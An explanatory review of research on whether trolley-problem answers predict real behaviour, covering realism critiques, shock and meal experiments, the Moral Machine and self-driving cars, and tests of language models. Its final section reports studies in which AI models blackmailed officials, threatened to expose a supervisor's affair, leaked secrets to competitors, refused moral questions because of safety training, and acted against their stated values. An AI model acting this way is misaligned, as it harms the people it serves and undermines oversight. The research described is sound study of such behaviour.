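*Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) questions whether psychologists can learn much about the rest of moral life from "sacrificial dilemmas", in which harming one person is the only way to save several. The paper distinguishes three kinds of realism. An experiment has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if it resembles events in ordinary life, and psychological realism if it engages the same mental processes as the situations it stands for.

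In one small study, 84 students each read one of the two standard trolley cases. Of those who read the footbridge case, 63% found it at least a little funny, compared with 33% for the switch case. In a second small study, 223 other people rated how realistic several scenarios were on a seven-point scale. The footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9, while a scenario about a young woman considering an abortion averaged 6.5. A dilemma that psychologists used before trolleys became popular, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, averaged 4.8.

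The third study is the most important for the argument, because even defenders of artificial experiments agree that the experiments must engage the same psychological processes as real situations. People with strong moral convictions usually feel uncomfortable about having a friend, doctor or colleague who disagrees with them. Among 48 people who judged the trolley cases, this pattern appeared only in those who found the cases relatively realistic. The sample was very small, though, and the result for the switch case was only just statistically significant.

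An earlier version of the paper, by Bauman, McGraw and Warren (2012), summarizes four studies as evidence that trolley problems lack psychological realism and have problems with internal validity. The validity problems arise because variants usually differ in several ways at once. Pushing a man off a footbridge involves touching him, standing next to him and using his body, so comparing it with flipping the switch isn't enough to tell which of these features people object to.

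Participants may also respond to a different scenario from the one they were given. In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues excluded anyone who said they couldn't take the scenario seriously, which was 5% of participants in one study and 12% in another. Among those who remained, doubts about whether the act would work still affected their answers. If someone thinks the large man's body has only a one in five chance of stopping the trolley, they expect pushing him to kill one person and save one on average. That person may refuse to push without objecting to sacrificing one person for five.

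None of this counts against using a trolley case as a counterexample. Bauman and colleagues were criticizing psychologists, not philosophers, and they don't object to dilemmas as such. They suggest putting the same trade-offs in settings where people really face them, such as product safety, layoffs and scarce medical treatment.

### Five mice and one mouse

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared what people say about such a dilemma with what they do in one. They first gave 208 Ghent University students an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas. In one, the only way to get five children out of a burning building is to push a man through a locked window to his death (British Psychological Society, *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, 2018). The students rated how appropriate it would be to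 sacrifice the one person in each dilemma.

A week or two later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time. Each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never shocked any mice. A separate group of 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, read a description of the same set-up and said whether they would press the button.

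| | Imagined mice | Real mice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button, or said they would | 66% | 84% |
| Change in the odds of pressing for each extra point of approval on the ten dilemmas | × 2.14 | × 1.35 |
| Approximate 95% range for that change | 1.1 to 4.3 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The odds are the chance of pressing divided by the chance of not pressing. The approval scale ran from 1 to 5. The ranges in the last row follow from the published test statistics, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no link. Answers to the ten dilemmas therefore predicted what students said about imagined mice, but did not clearly predict what they did with real ones.

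Psychopathic traits, empathy and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict which Ghent students pressed the button either. Earlier research had found that people with psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one for many in hypothetical dilemmas, which led some psychologists to suspect that such answers reflect callousness rather than concern for the greater number. The Ghent students' answers to the ten dilemmas showed the same link. Students who approved more of sacrificing one person in those dilemmas felt less discomfort and had fewer doubts about their choice to press the button or not, and if they pressed it, they did so sooner.

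The results also fit poorly with Joshua Greene's influential theory that refusals to sacrifice one person come mainly from emotion, while decisions to save the greater number come from deliberate reasoning. Refusals fell from 34% with a described mouse to 16% with a live one in the laboratory, whereas the theory seems to predict a rise, because a live mouse should arouse more emotion.

### Do mice count?

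Bostyn and colleagues used animals because human victims would have had to consent, unlike the person on the side track. They argue that the conflict between harming one and saving several is the same whoever the victims are, and cite research suggesting that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders. Students' empathy for mice did not affect the main results. Students who approved of sacrificing people in the ten dilemmas were also more likely to say they would shock the single imagined mouse, which suggests that they saw the two kinds of case as related.

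That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because many people think that humans, unlike mice, have a right not to be sacrificed. Robert Nozick discussed the view that we should be utilitarians about animals and Kantians about people. Someone who holds that view would press the button without hesitation but refuse to push the man off the footbridge, and the two choices would be consistent.

A greater weakness is that the students weren't sure the shocks were real. They reported afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% certain that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues reply that the students were still very uncomfortable, and that the results didn't change when they excluded those who had been completely certain there would be no shock. Even so, the study may have compared an imagined dilemma with one that many participants half suspected was staged.

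The statistics also don't fully support the headlines. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another don't establish that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. The table shows why, since the range for real mice includes the 2.14 found for imagined ones. Only about 30 students didn't press the button, so there was little variation to predict.

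In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and call the study "far from conclusive". They add that it had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one for imagined mice. This is a fair argument against a strong link, but the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene made a different objection. They said psychologists mostly use trolley cases to find out why the same person answers the switch and footbridge cases differently, rather than to sort people into types. The cases could help explain that difference even if nobody's answers predicted their behaviour.

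### Meals, shocks and dollars

The finding that people are more willing to sacrifice one for many in real dilemmas than in hypothetical ones depends on the kind of harm. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe their earlier experiment with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch to stop five children from losing a meal, but another child would then lose one.

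| Harm and participants | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Ghent students | 66% | 84% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals were a gift from the experimenters, so the children gained no matter what happened, and that any loss would occur weeks later on another continent. These differences may well explain the reversal. But if they do, a researcher who knows only that a dilemma is real can't predict which way people's behaviour will differ from their answers to the hypothetical version.

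Colman and colleagues also tried a footbridge version, in which participants could save five meals by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. As usual, clearly fewer people judged this permissible than clicking the switch, which is the contrast that gave rise to the trolley problem. But there was no significant difference in how many people took each action. The experiment can't prove that the true difference is zero, and dragging a photograph is very different from pushing a man.

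Bostyn later repeated the experiment with human victims and real shocks that were painful but safe. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants in two studies could let two people receive a shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted behaviour, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. How close participants stood to the people they might shock made no significant difference.

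After watching the first shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Others gave reasons unrelated to numbers, such as that two people suffering together at least have each other. Most of these considerations can't arise in the original trolley case, because its victims have no past and the bystander chooses only once. A theory that considered only the number of people harmed and whether the agent caused the harm would treat the second choice the same as the first.

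Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether answers to trolley questions predict conduct years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered such questions four or five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were more likely to always choose the smaller loss of money. The old answers therefore gave some information about later conduct, at least when the new task still used a picture of a trolley and the stakes were a dollar.

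The explanation for the answers carried over less well. Dickinson also had scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. People with higher scores were less likely to choose the smaller loss consistently when the lives at stake were hypothetical, but more likely to do so when the bonuses were real. Using only the hypothetical answers, a psychologist would have wrongly predicted how cognitive reflection related to the choices about bonuses.

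*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the wider literature, calls the evidence that answers to trolley problems predict moral behaviour "rather mixed". It also notes that many studies measured the answer, the behaviour or both only once. A single choice is a noisy measure of a person's disposition, so some of the links that look weak may be stronger.

### Forty million answers about cars

The Moral Machine, the largest attempt to apply trolley cases to a practical problem, is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after visitors had made 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes "substantial cross-cultural variation" in those decisions.

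The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues found three broad groups of countries with different preferences. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was much weaker in an "Eastern" group that included Japan and several other Asian countries than in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries. The visitors had chosen to take part, and most of those who gave their details were young, male and educated, so the averages don't represent any country's population.

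Before these results appeared, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016) objected that programming a car is not much like facing a trolley. The bystander decides alone and in a moment, while companies, regulators and customers decide together and in advance how a car should behave. The trolley case also sets aside legal responsibility, which manufacturers cannot do. Above all, a car must act on estimates of what might happen. Fried raised the same difficulty about risk for trolley cases generally.

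Suppose a car has a 10% chance of killing two people on the crossing if it brakes in its lane, and a 25% chance of killing one cyclist if it swerves. Braking causes 0.2 deaths on average and swerving causes 0.25, so a car designed to minimize deaths should brake. The Moral Machine would present the same situation as a choice between two deaths and one, and most visitors would choose swerving.

Defenders could answer that the survey measures how much people value different lives, and that engineers can multiply those values by the probabilities. That works only if people value lives the same way when the risk of death is small. A person who would save a child rather than a pensioner from certain death may not want cars to impose slightly more risk on every pensioner they pass. The car would also need to detect people's ages, which it can't do when it can't reliably distinguish a cyclist from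 a bin bag.

People's opinions about self-driving cars may not predict which ones they would buy. In a 2016 study, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted others to buy them, but they themselves preferred a car that protected its passengers.

### Asking language models

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to AI systems. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested language models from several companies on 27 scenarios from the collection Absurd Trolley Problems and compared their answers with more than 100 million human votes. Some models, notably OpenAI's, were consistent and usually agreed with the majority. Others were erratic, especially when a scenario was abstract or involved self-interest.

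Agreement with these votes is weak evidence of good judgement. Many of the scenarios are jokes, so the worry about humour applies to the people who voted. Many people also already know the trolley problem. When Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology students, 64% recognized the switch case. A language model's training data contains far more discussion of trolleys than any student has read, so a model can simply repeat the usual answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* put Moral Machine dilemmas to models trained to have different preferences. It reports that models often refused to answer at first because of their safety training, and cautions that this training may also have shaped the answers they did give.

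Giving a model a task and the power to act is a better guide to its conduct than asking it moral questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses the 2025 experiments in which Claude 4 threatened to expose a supervisor's affair. In these simulated companies, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors once they had autonomy and conflicting goals, although they scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement. This is good evidence that high scores on moral questions don't guarantee good conduct. It doesn't settle whether trolley answers in particular predict conduct at all, because a model that usually answers well could still behave better on average than one that answers badly.

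*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a method that could help to settle this question. It offered twenty models a choice between tasks and then made them carry out the one they chose, so each choice had a consequence. It also cites a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take. The 2026 paper's tasks did not involve sacrificing one person for several, but a researcher could adapt the design. For example, an agent that manages a computer network might be able to save five customers' files only by deleting a sixth customer's. Comparing what the agent did with its answer to the switch case would test how well the answer predicted its behaviour, provided the task had no surface resemblance to a trolley problem.
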